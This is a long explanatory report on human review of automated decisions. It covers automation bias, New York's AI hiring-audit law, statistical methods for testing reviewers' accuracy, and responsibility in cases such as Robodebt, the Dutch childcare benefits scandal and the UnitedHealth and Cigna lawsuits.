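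Some earlier research found less automation bias among people who had to answer for their decisions, but public scrutiny may not have the same effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that, just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, with little change in defendants' misconduct. The judges may have been protecting themselves more than improving their judgement.

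### What a framework may assume about a reviewer

In September 2025 the EDPS listed twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight. Five are mainly about how systems, rules and workplaces operate. One of these is the belief that a system will meet only the conditions its designers expected. The EDPS illustrates the five with real cases, including a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white lorry against a bright sky. The experiments are more directly relevant to the other seven.

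| Assumption that EDPS rejects | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Automation does not influence human judgement | It influenced radiologists, judges and, to a smaller extent, the JRC's participants |
| People and machines work better together | True in the Swedish mammography trial, but most judges did worse than the algorithm |
| Explanations improve oversight | Seeing a model's reasoning did not protect physicians from misleading diagnoses |
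| Oversight can make up for a poor system | Call workers caught many wrong scores, but they had correct records to consult |
| Reviewers know what to do | The JRC's participants asked for guidance on when to override |
| Reviewers are able to do the task | Skill differed greatly between judges, and wrong advice misled even very experienced radiologists |
| Reviewers have suitable intentions | The JRC's participants put their employer's interests before fairness |

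Several of these assumptions hold in some settings, though the EDPS is right that nobody should take them for granted. For example, the EDPS describes an experiment with 220 clinicians in which wrong advice about antidepressants did more harm when it came with a simple explanation, but it also cites research by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which well-designed explanations reduced overreliance.

EDPS also illustrates the need for suitable intentions with a case from outside the laboratory, Australia's Robodebt scheme. From 2016 to 2019, the scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent them debt notices. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but many processed them without a proper check because managers set volume targets. Better training in how the system worked would not have removed that pressure.

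Whether a reviewer improves on a system also depends on how good the system is. Review reduces the total number of mistakes only if

share of outputs that are wrong × share of those she corrects > share that are right × share of those she wrongly changes

Suppose the officers at the benefits office correct 80% of wrong flags and mistakenly clear 10% of correct ones. If 300 of 1,000 flags are wrong, they correct 240 and mistakenly clear 70, so mistakes fall from 300 to 130. If the office then buys a better system with only 30 wrong flags in 1,000, the same officers correct 24 and mistakenly clear 97, so mistakes rise from 30 to 103. Their review may still be worthwhile if wrongly refusing a claimant is more than about four times as bad as making an improper payment, but the office should make that choice openly. The EDPS also warns that people lose vigilance when errors are rare, so the officers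 may become less careful.

Framework designers can therefore safely assume that what a reviewer sees will influence her decisions, and that she is more likely to catch errors if she has independent evidence, relevant skill and time to use them. They can't assume that adding a reviewer will reduce mistakes, that a warning about automation bias, which the EU's AI Act might prompt, will protect her from it, or that two reviewers with the same training will perform alike. They also can't rely on a result from the week the system was introduced, because both the system's errors and the reviewer's skills may change.

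## How audits test, or fail to test, human review

The experiments on radiologists and judges worked because the researchers could establish, at least approximately, which answers were right. An auditor could use similar methods in a benefits office or a hiring department. The main kinds of AI audit examine the software or the organisation's documents, and seldom check what the reviewers decided. Accountants and airport security services have tested human review for years, and some of their methods would also work for testing people who review automated decisions.

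### New York's bias audits

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

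The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretionary decision. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it, and DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the phrase to three situations:

- The employer relies only on the tool's output, such as a score or ranking.
- It considers other criteria too, but gives the output more weight than any of them.
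- It uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

If a recruiter gives 40% of the weight to a tool's score, 30% to the CV and 30% to a work sample, the law applies. If she weighs the three equally, the score doesn't outweigh anything, and the employer doesn't have to have the tool audited or notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, points out that two employers could therefore use identical software and have different duties. Few recruiters work with explicit percentages, so in practice whether the law applies depends on how the employer describes its own hiring process. The UK's data-protection regulator suspects that many British employers get a similar question wrong.

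The scope of the law therefore depends on how recruiters use the output, but the auditor doesn't have to examine how they use it. The main figure in a bias audit is the *impact ratio*, which compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In DCWP's example, 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women move forward. Their selection rates are 48% and 47%, so the women's impact ratio is about 0.98. If the tool produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. American employers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), DCWP's guide to the law, says that the law requires no specific action in response to the results, although other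 laws against discrimination still apply.

An audit based on scores does not cover the recruiter's decisions. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. The recruiter then interviews 30 of the men and 15 of the women. The women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.5, but the published audit still shows 1.0.

When an audit uses selection rates, the figures may include the recruiter's choices, because DCWP lets the auditor count people who moved forward after the tool was used. The auditor then can't tell how much of a disparity came from the tool and how much from the recruiter. The data can also come from several employers that use the same tool, so one employer's biased recruiters may have little effect on the combined ratio. Whichever rate the auditor uses, the ratio doesn't measure whether the recruiter chose well, since choosing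 candidates at random would produce impact ratios close to 1.0.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) make a similar criticism in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. Their company, Eticas, audits such tools, and they report that human decisions made after a tool gives its output have significantly changed who gets hired. They write that a model's figures can show who ranked highly, but not who received or accepted an offer.

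### Finding the audits

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students looked for published audits and notices from 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audits from 18 and notices from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. They may have had no such tool, decided that theirs was out of scope, or sent their notices by email. The researchers use the term *null compliance* for cases where outsiders can't tell whether an employer is violating the law or is exempt from it.

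Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason not to publish them. The maximum fine for a single continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and *Null Compliance* notes that a discrimination case can cost far more.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had reviewed published audits from 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached DCWP. Timko and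 Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that one test caller was told to complain to the employer suspected of the violation.

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It may have become more active since then. In a November alert, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale reports that the agency has a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and expects it to enforce its rules more aggressively in general.

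The Comptroller's staff found problems with the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the publication of results. Solving them all would give the public better information about the tools, but it would not show whether recruiters read the applications that a tool ranked low. DCWP has promised to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate, which could produce some evidence of how much weight recruiters give to a score.

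### Certificates and conformity assessments

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which draws on its authors' experience of New York's audits, distinguishes *direct assessment*, in which the auditor tests the system, from *indirect verification*, in which the organisation tests it and the auditor checks the evidence submitted. Indirect verification is cheaper for a large organisation with its own audit team, but direct assessment offers more protection against rubber-stamping.

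Certification against ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, verifies human review mostly indirectly. ISO/IEC 42006, the 2025 standard for the bodies that issue these certificates, builds on ISO's general rules for certification. Under those rules, auditors first check whether an organisation is ready, then whether it follows its own management system in practice. They return for a surveillance audit at least once a year and recertify the organisation every three years.

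How much an auditor learns about reviewers depends on what the organisation has promised to do. If the benefits office's procedure requires a manager to reopen 20 of each officer's decisions every year, the auditor can ask for the results and notice if there are none. If the procedure only requires "review by a trained officer", the auditor can ask for training certificates and a few completed reviews, but an officer who confirms every flag in ten seconds has both. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) describes the standard as operating on an organisation's management processes and not on "the AI system's measured behavior". The standard does not operate on officers' measured behaviour either.

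In the EU, a high-risk AI system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market, but often no outside auditor is involved. In seven of the eight areas of high-risk use listed in the AI Act, including public benefits, credit and hiring, the provider makes the assessment itself. It checks its own quality-management system, compares its technical documents with the Act's requirements and confirms that the design process matches those documents. For biometric systems, the eighth area, the provider can also do this if it has fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise, an approved outside organisation (a *notified body*) must be involved. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing procedures for those products, many of which involve a notified body.

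The technical documents must include an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs. The company that sells the benefits office its flagging system might write that officers need to see the bank entry behind each flag, and then confirm that the screen shows it. A notified body might make the same assessment more sceptically, but it too would be examining the product before any officer at the office had used it.

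### An auditors' list of risks

Auditors often work from a *taxonomy*, a structured list of things that can go wrong. The latest version of Eticas's taxonomy, dated July 2026, has 70 active entries in ten categories. One category, Autonomy and Agency, covers automation bias, overreliance and the loss of meaningful human control. But Eticas still classes it as "emerging" and has not published it. It is also outside the five categories for which the company has defined its testing method. The published Governance category covers responsibilities and decision rights. An auditor could use it to check whether an officer has the authority to override a flag, but not how well she uses that authority.

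Human judgement is one of many unfinished subjects in the taxonomy, where 38 of the 70 entries are still emerging. Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that naming a risk is the easy part and that an auditor also needs a test, a measurement and a scale for judging the result. They show all three for the leakage of personal information. In a public benchmark, an older model, GPT-4-0314, revealed email addresses in 0% of trials when the prompt gave no example of doing so, in 51% after one example and in 84% after three. The model gets an E for those rates, the worst grade on the taxonomy's scale.

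An entry on automation bias could follow the same pattern. The auditor would show officers flags that the auditor knows to be wrong and measure the share they confirm. The auditor could repeat the test with four files a week, then 20, then 40, much as the benchmark increased the pressure on the model. Someone would also have to decide what share should be graded E. Eticas has not published any of this, although Galdon Clavell and González Sendino report that the company's fuller audits measure how human interventions change outcomes for different groups. Such a measurement could show that a recruiter favours men, but not that she misses good candidates of both sexes.

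### A signature is not enough

Financial auditors have long had to test other people's reviews. A *management review control* is a manager's check of a company's figures, meant to catch errors before the accounts are published. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, has rules on how to test these controls. Its *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) warns that a manager's signature provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review works. The same is true when a benefits officer clicks "confirm" on a flag.

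The main rules are in the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing a company's internal controls. An auditor first tests a control's *design*, meaning whether it would catch serious errors if a competent person with enough authority carried it out as prescribed. Suppose the benefits office tells officers to phone claimants only about deposits over £1,000. Even a careful officer would then have no reason to ask about the £900 that one claimant's sister repaid, so the design is at fault.

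The auditor then tests whether the control *operates* as designed. The PCAOB ranks four kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest. The table applies them to the officer who confirms every flag in ten seconds.

| Evidence | In the benefits office | What the auditor might find |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask her how she reviews a flag | She describes the procedure correctly |
| Observation | Watch her review several flags | She reads each file carefully while the auditor is there |
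| Inspection | Read the reasons and documents in her files | Every file contains the same stock phrase |
| Re-performance | Decide the same claims again and compare the results | About 30% of the flags she confirmed are wrong |

Inquiry ranks as the weakest kind of audit evidence and is never sufficient alone for concluding that a control is effective. The interviews that New York has promised are a form of inquiry, and its demonstrations of hiring tools are not much stronger evidence.

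The PCAOB illustrates re-performance with a company that has four branches. Each month, a financial manager at every branch compares expenses with last year's figures and the forecast, and investigates any difference above a set threshold. The auditor considers whether the threshold is low enough to catch a serious error. For selected months, the auditor then repeats the comparison with the same information and checks whether the manager found the same differences and resolved them properly. If the information comes from a computer system, the auditor has to test that too, because a faulty report could lead the manager and the auditor to the same wrong answer.

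Two other rules would be useful in the benefits office. An auditor may not conclude that a control works just because no one has detected errors, so an office couldn't cite a low number of appeals as proof that its officers decide well. Auditors should vary their tests from year to year so that the company can't predict them.

Clear rules haven't guaranteed good audits. The PCAOB inspected 309 audits in 2010 and found that in 46 of them, or 15%, the auditors had too little evidence for their opinion on the company's controls. Inadequate testing of management reviews was a common fault. Financial auditors look for errors large enough to mislead investors. Wrongly refusing one person £400 would make no visible difference to a benefits office's accounts, so an auditor who wanted to protect claimants would have to look for much smaller errors.

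### Two offices with the same override rate

Re-performance can distinguish between offices whose own statistics look identical. Suppose Office A and Office B each receive 1,000 flags, 300 of them wrong, and each overturns 60.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags overturned | 45 of 300 (15%) | 10 of 300 (3.3%) |
| Right flags overturned | 15 of 700 (2.1%) | 50 of 700 (7.1%) |
| Override rate | 6% | 6% |
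| Mistakes after review | 270 | 340 |

Both offices miss most of the errors, but Office A's review reduces the number of mistakes from 300 to 270. Office B's review raises it to 340, so Office B would make fewer mistakes if its officers confirmed every flag. A bank could discover a difference like this by tracking how its overridden loans performed, but not by looking at its override rate.

Psychologists have a measure of how well someone tells two kinds of case apart. It is called *d′* (pronounced "d-prime") and comes from signal detection theory, which researchers developed for tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar. For the benefits office, the formula is

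d′ = z(share of wrong flags overturned) − z(share of right flags overturned)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Half of the curve lies below 0, so z(50%) is 0. Since 15% of the curve lies below −1.036, z(15%) is −1.036. The two offices' results are

Office A: −1.036 − (−2.025) ≈ 0.99

Office B: −1.834 − (−1.465) ≈ −0.37

A score of 0 means that officers overturn correct and incorrect flags at the same rate, as they would if they chose at random. Higher scores are better. Office B's negative score means that its officers are more likely to overturn a correct flag than an incorrect one, perhaps because they trust the wrong kind of explanation from claimants.

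The d′ measure separates officers' ability to recognise a wrong flag from their willingness to overturn one. If Office A's officers became more willing to overturn flags but no better at recognising wrong ones, they might overturn half of the wrong flags. With d′ still at 0.99, they would also overturn about 16% of the correct ones, and their override rate would rise from 6% to about 26%. Whether this would be an improvement depends on how the office weighs a wrongful refusal against an improper payment.

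The calculation assumes that the evidence in both kinds of case follows bell curves of equal width, which may not be true of benefits claims. It also can't be done for an officer who overturns nothing, because z(0%) is infinite. For her, the office need only report that she caught none of the errors. The larger practical difficulty is that the office has to know which flags are wrong. It can find out by planting cases or by having someone decide real ones again.

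### Planting known errors

Airport security services routinely plant cases through *threat image projection*. While a screener examines X-ray images of passengers' bags, software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb. A message then tells her that the threat was fictitious if she raised the alarm, or that she missed it if she let the bag through. Her supervisors can use the results to record how many threats she detects during her ordinary work, since real bombs are far too rare to provide such a record. The fictitious threats may also help keep her alert.

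The benefits office could *seed* its queue in the same way. It might copy 50 closed files in which the claimant was clearly entitled to the money, change the personal details and attach a wrong flag to each. It would also need files with flags known to be right, because otherwise an officer could get a perfect score by clearing every file. Seeding would be easier if officers, like employees at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, didn't know which requests the model had flagged.

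Suppose the officers catch 40 of the 50 wrong flags. The obvious estimate is that they catch 80% of such errors, but with so few cases, luck could have raised or lowered the result. A standard formula for the range of plausible rates, the Wilson interval, is

(p + c²/2n ± c × √(p(1 − p)/n + c²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + c²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases, and c is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence level. With p = 0.8 and n = 50, the range is roughly 67% to 89%. If officers caught 160 of 200 errors, the range would narrow to about 74% to 85%, but at half an hour per file, the test would take 100 hours of their time instead of 25.

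The results are much less precise for individuals. Dividing the 50 wrong flags among five officers gives each of them ten. An officer who catches eight might have a true catch rate of anything from 49% to 94%, so the test can't reliably rank officers who scored seven, eight and nine. It would still expose the ten-second officer if she caught none of her ten, because her true rate would then probably be below 28%.

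Seeded cases can mislead if they are easier than real ones. An invented file might contain one obvious clue, such as a bank transfer labelled "loan repayment", while a real claimant may have several unexplained deposits and no paperwork. Officers may also learn to recognise the invented files. To check for both problems, the office can compare the results with a second review of real claims. If officers catch 80% of seeded errors but only 15% of the errors in their ordinary work, the seeded test has overstated their performance.

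### Blind second review and time per case

In a *blind second review*, another officer decides the same claim without seeing the first officer's decision. Ideally, she doesn't see the flag either, because it could mislead both of them in the same way. When the officers disagree, a third person can investigate, for example by calling the claimant.

An audit's findings depend on which files the auditor reopens. In both hypothetical offices, officers confirmed 940 flags. About 27% of those flags were wrong in Office A and 31% in Office B, so an auditor who reopened 100 confirmed flags from each office could easily fail to notice any difference. The offices differ much more in their overturned flags. Officers were right to overturn 75% of them in Office A and only 17% in Office B, so in a sample of 20 from each office, the auditor would expect to find about 15 good decisions in Office A and three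 in Office B. An auditor who sampled only refusals, because those do the most obvious harm, would miss this difference.

The rate of agreement between two reviewers can also give a false impression. Suppose each of them confirms 94% of flags, choosing at random. They will both confirm 0.94 × 0.94 of the flags and both overturn 0.06 × 0.06, so they will agree on about 89% by chance alone. *Cohen's kappa* is a common statistic that corrects for this:

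kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two officers agree on 90% of the flags, kappa is about 0.11, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A manager who heard only the 90% figure would probably think their judgement was much more consistent than it is.

Checking the time spent on each case is the easiest test, and it works best for identifying inadequate reviews. Nobody can read a 12-page file in ten seconds, so an auditor who finds such times can conclude that the officer didn't review the claim properly, even without knowing the right answer. A long time doesn't prove a careful review, so an auditor could use the times mainly to decide where to look more closely, perhaps by reopening every decision made in under a minute. The auditor should still reopen some slower decisions at random, partly because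 an officer who knows about the one-minute rule can wait a minute before deciding.

### Where the tests run into difficulty

The error rates above can only be calculated if each case has a right answer, and discretionary decisions may not have one. An auditor could test officers only on cases where several experts independently reach the same conclusion, but those are likely to be the easy ones. Suppose 60% of wrong flags are clear-cut, and officers catch 90% of those but only 30% of the rest. They catch 66% overall, but a test limited to clear-cut cases would give a rate of 90%. For the remaining cases, the auditor can instead compare two officers' decisions and reasons.

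Officers may also behave differently once they know about the test. This can help if they read every file carefully because any of them might be planted. But if an officer believes that most planted files contain wrong flags, she might start clearing doubtful claims to protect her score. Planting many files with correct flags makes that strategy less attractive. Telling officers that tests take place, without revealing when or which files, is fairer than keeping the programme secret.

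Organisations can also influence the results. Auditors usually rely on data from the organisation they are auditing, so a manager could choose the most careful officer's files for the sample. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators fully re-examine a small, random percentage of audited AI systems, working alongside each system's developers and auditors. Regulators could extend this idea to human review by choosing the sample of decisions themselves.

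Testing takes staff time that an office could spend on claims. Reviewing 100 seeded files, half with wrong flags and half with right ones, and giving 100 real claims a second review would take about 100 hours at half an hour each. That is a fifth of the 500 hours the office needs for its 1,000 flags. If the findings helped Office A catch half of its wrong flags instead of 15%, the test would prevent 105 wrongful refusals a year, or about one for every hour of testing. If managers ignored the findings, the hours would be wasted. The PCAOB asks for more evidence where a control carries more risk, and an office could likewise test refusals of rent money more heavily than small adjustments.

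Seeding can also harm claimants. If the office attached 50 wrong flags to live claims and officers caught 80% of them, ten people would lose payments because of the test. Using copies of closed files avoids this, as long as the software removes them before it sends a letter or changes a payment. The copies still contain information about real people's finances unless someone has thoroughly anonymised them, and they delay the real claims behind them in the queue. A blind second review of real decisions carries less of this risk. If it finds a wrong refusal, the office can restore the claimant's payments and pay her what she is owed.

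## Who is held responsible when human review fails

An audit may find that a benefits officer wrongly refused a claim, but that doesn't settle who is responsible for the mistake. The managers could blame the officer. The officer could blame the software for flagging the claim, and the software company could reply that it instructs officers in its manual to check every flag. Each answer is hard to disprove if no rule defines what the officer was supposed to decide.

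When human review fails, the reviewer may take the blame for a result she had no real power to change. Or nobody may take the blame, because the provider, the deployer and the reviewer each treat the decision as someone else's.

In a 2016 working paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* to describe how the person nearest a machine takes the blame when something goes wrong, which protects the machine and the company behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

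### The person at the wheel

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with an Uber employee at the wheel. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, reconstruct the last seconds from the official accident report. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but nobody had programmed it to recognise people crossing the road outside a pedestrian crossing. For 4.1 seconds it classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other". It warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about as long as a person takes to react.

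In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after driving itself for 19 minutes. Uber expected the operator to keep her hands hovering over the wheel without touching it. She had been looking down for the last six seconds before the crash, allegedly at her phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

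The Uber crash is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, because an attentive operator might have seen the pedestrian without any warning. Chiodo and colleagues also overstate when they write that the law failed to hold the company accountable in any way, since Uber reached a private settlement with the victim's family. But the criminal case dealt only with the operator's inattention, even though Uber had designed a job that made inattention likely.

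### Robodebt

When office decisions go wrong, one person is rarely to blame. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which harmed hundreds of thousands of people over several years, staff had volume targets that discouraged proper checks.

Australians on benefits reported their income every fortnight, and the law based their payments on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office often had only annual figures. The Robodebt scheme spread the annual income evenly over the year and treated any difference from the reported income as a possible debt. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job and then claimed benefits, correctly reporting no income. Her average income would be A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights she received benefits.

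On paper, officials still had to establish that a debt existed. Before Robodebt, compliance officers investigated income discrepancies themselves and could ask an employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the payslips, sometimes from years earlier. If they didn't, the department could base the debt on their average income.

The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned about averaging in 2014, before the scheme began. It mainly criticised ministers and senior officials.

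Recipients bore the consequences first, as the government claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. It later refunded what it had collected, paid A$112 million to settle a class action and agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million. In 2024 the Public Service Commissioner found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had breached the public service's code of conduct. The Commissioner could not punish those who had already left.

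If anyone was made to answer for the system's errors, it was the recipients, who had to disprove a calculation that no official had properly checked. Front-line staff were not the ones mainly blamed.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, mostly in the decade before 2019. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose which applications to examine, and one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch national.

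On paper, an official reviewed the applications with the highest risk scores, but according to a 2021 Amnesty International report, the official received no information about why an application had scored highly. Officials therefore couldn't check the basis for a score, and they began each review knowing that the model had flagged the parent as suspicious.

They also believed they had no discretion over the amount to recover. If a parent received €10,000 in benefits and had to contribute €500 of her own, but could prove only €400, the authority would demand the whole €10,000 back. The country's highest administrative court accepted this approach for years, then ruled in October 2019 that the law allowed a proportionate amount. The law had therefore always allowed a caseworker to reduce a demand she thought was excessive, although the authority's own rules and the court's earlier rulings required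 her to recover the full amount.

A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It criticised the tax authority and ministers, parliament for passing such a strict law, and the courts for upholding it. Each could blame another, because officials had followed the law as the courts read it, the courts had deferred to parliament's wording, and politicians could fault how officials had carried it out.

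The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the next election and formed another government. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation, partly because the state has immunity for tasks of this kind. Many parents had lost their savings or homes. Parents whom the government recognises as victims receive at least €30,000, but assessing their full losses has taken years.

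### The promise that a doctor would decide

Two lawsuits in the United States concern health insurers that had promised that humans would make decisions. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, private versions of the public health insurance for older Americans. Its subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, a program that estimates how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need by comparing them with about six million earlier patients.

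The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter critical of the insurance industry, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

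The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) quotes UnitedHealth's plan documents as saying that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. The plaintiffs allege that the program replaced the doctors, but a company spokesperson said it is not used to make coverage determinations, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

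Staff may have had little freedom to disagree with the program. Potter reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day prediction, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, a reviewer could still allow one patient extra days, but she would need to offset them with shorter stays for others.

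The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides the state laws they relied on. The surviving claims allege that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, and they are limited to the terms in the plan documents. The case continues because the company had stated in those documents who would decide. If it had promised only "a fair review", the plaintiffs would have had much more trouble identifying a broken promise.

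In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it had designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also produce records of how its AI Review Board oversaw the program, the names of the board's members, and documents on how it evaluates, pays and disciplines the staff who recommend care after a hospital stay. It does not have to reveal the source code. UnitedHealth had objected to identifying everyone involved in ending patients' coverage because there were thousands of them. With that many people involved, a patient would struggle to find out who had decided their case.

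No court has yet decided whether the program replaced the doctors, and a trial is at least a year away. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the magistrate judge's timetable from May, gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and sets 6 December 2027 as the approximate date when the case should be ready for trial. These dates may move, because at a hearing in September the judge let UnitedHealth add a new defence and told both sides to propose further extensions (Elkins, 2026).

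The lawsuit over Cigna's PxDx system alleges that doctors signed denials without reading the files. PxDx compares the diagnosis on a claim with the treatments Cigna will cover for it. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had used it to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

The patients argue that their plans required a medical director to decide whether treatment was necessary. Cigna replies that PxDx is simple software for sorting claims, doesn't use AI and runs after treatment. A federal judge in California let part of the case go ahead in March 2025, and Potter reports that Cigna was still fighting it in September 2026. In both lawsuits, patients have had to pay for care themselves while the courts decide what the promised review required.

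### A formal account of the reviewer's part

Chiodo and colleagues argue that disputes like these are hard to settle because "human in the loop" can describe very different arrangements. They draw on *computability theory*, the branch of mathematics that studies what machines can calculate. They model the reviewer as the oracle in an *oracle machine*, a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source (the oracle) and continue with the answer. They also use the idea of a *reduction*, a way of solving one problem by using answers to another.

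They count a question to the reviewer as a *real query* only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. Letting her stop the process doesn't count. Let x be the case, g(x) the program's output for it, and f the function that gives the reviewer's answer to whatever she is shown. They then distinguish three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Result | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
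| *Trivial monitoring* (a total function) | g(x), or nothing if she stops it | The officer can block a refusal but can't approve the claim |
| *Endpoint action* (a many-one reduction) | f(g(x)) | She sees the flag and chooses "confirm" or "clear", which settles the claim |
| *Involved interaction* (a Turing reduction) | Depends on her answers to several questions | The system asks whether the £900 is income, recalculates, and asks about the next deposit |

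In trivial monitoring, the reviewer can prevent the result but cannot change it. In an endpoint action, the reviewer gives one answer, and that answer is the result. In an involved interaction, the program can use the reviewer's first answer to choose its second question, and the number of questions may have no fixed limit.

Some review designs are mathematically possible but impractical for people. A program that asks a reviewer 20 fixed yes-or-no questions could in principle ask them to choose once from a list of every combination of answers instead, but that list would have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, entries. Chiodo and colleagues use a similar example to argue that designers need to consider human limits as well as the type of reduction.

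They therefore add five categories of failure, which they developed from consultations with start-ups and compared with earlier research:

- Machine components: the system can't recognise a repaid loan.
- Process and workflow: the officer has too little time or power.
- Human–machine interface: the screen hides the bank entry behind the flag.
- Human component: she is tired, biased or afraid to disagree.
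- Outside circumstances: the law or her employer makes unreasonable demands.

Chiodo and colleagues link failures of human review to how the reviewer is involved. A person who only monitors is especially prone to fatigue and automation bias. In an endpoint action, everything depends on one decision, so a poorly designed screen or a late notification does more damage. Repeated interaction gives the reviewer more influence, but a long series of clicks can hide that she never thought about any of them. These links are plausible, though Chiodo and colleagues did not measure how often each failure occurs.

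The model classifies review by what the reviewer's answers could change, so a careful officer and one who confirms every flag in ten seconds both count as performing an endpoint action. Chiodo and colleagues recognise this problem in the SCHUFA case, which they describe as a weak endpoint action that the court treated as trivial monitoring because lenders relied so heavily on the score.

Their most ambitious claim is that there is an "unavoidable" trade-off between explaining a decision and attributing responsibility for it. When a system asks the officer many questions, the questions and answers reveal some of how it reached its result, but it becomes harder to tell which answer or intermediate calculation caused a mistake. With a single "confirm" button, the officer's contribution is obvious, but the system's reasoning stays hidden.

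This argument is not a proof, and an office could reduce the conflict by keeping a copy of the system. Suppose the officer answered three questions and the system refused the claim. An investigator could change one answer and rerun the system to see whether the refusal depended on it. The method fails if the new answer leads to a question the officer was not asked, because nobody knows what the officer would have said.

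The trade-off also concerns who caused an outcome, but the law can assign responsibility on other grounds. The benefits office could be liable for the whole decision even if no one could identify the decisive answer. Responsibility can also be unclear in a simple arrangement. Robodebt involved little human review, but it took years and a royal commission to establish who was responsible. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that removing the person can spread responsibility among many parties.

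One suggestion is that courts look to British asbestos claims when the causes of a harm are hard to separate. In 2006 the House of Lords ruled on claims over mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, in workers whom several employers had exposed to asbestos. Nobody could prove which employer's fibres had caused the disease, so the Lords made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. Within months, Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma so that a victim could claim the full amount from any one employer, which could then seek contributions from the others. Parliament's version would suit a benefits claimant better, because she could sue the benefits office without first working out the software company's share of responsibility.

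### What liability law covers

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some circumstances, courts could also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused a system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of EU lawmakers agreeing on it.

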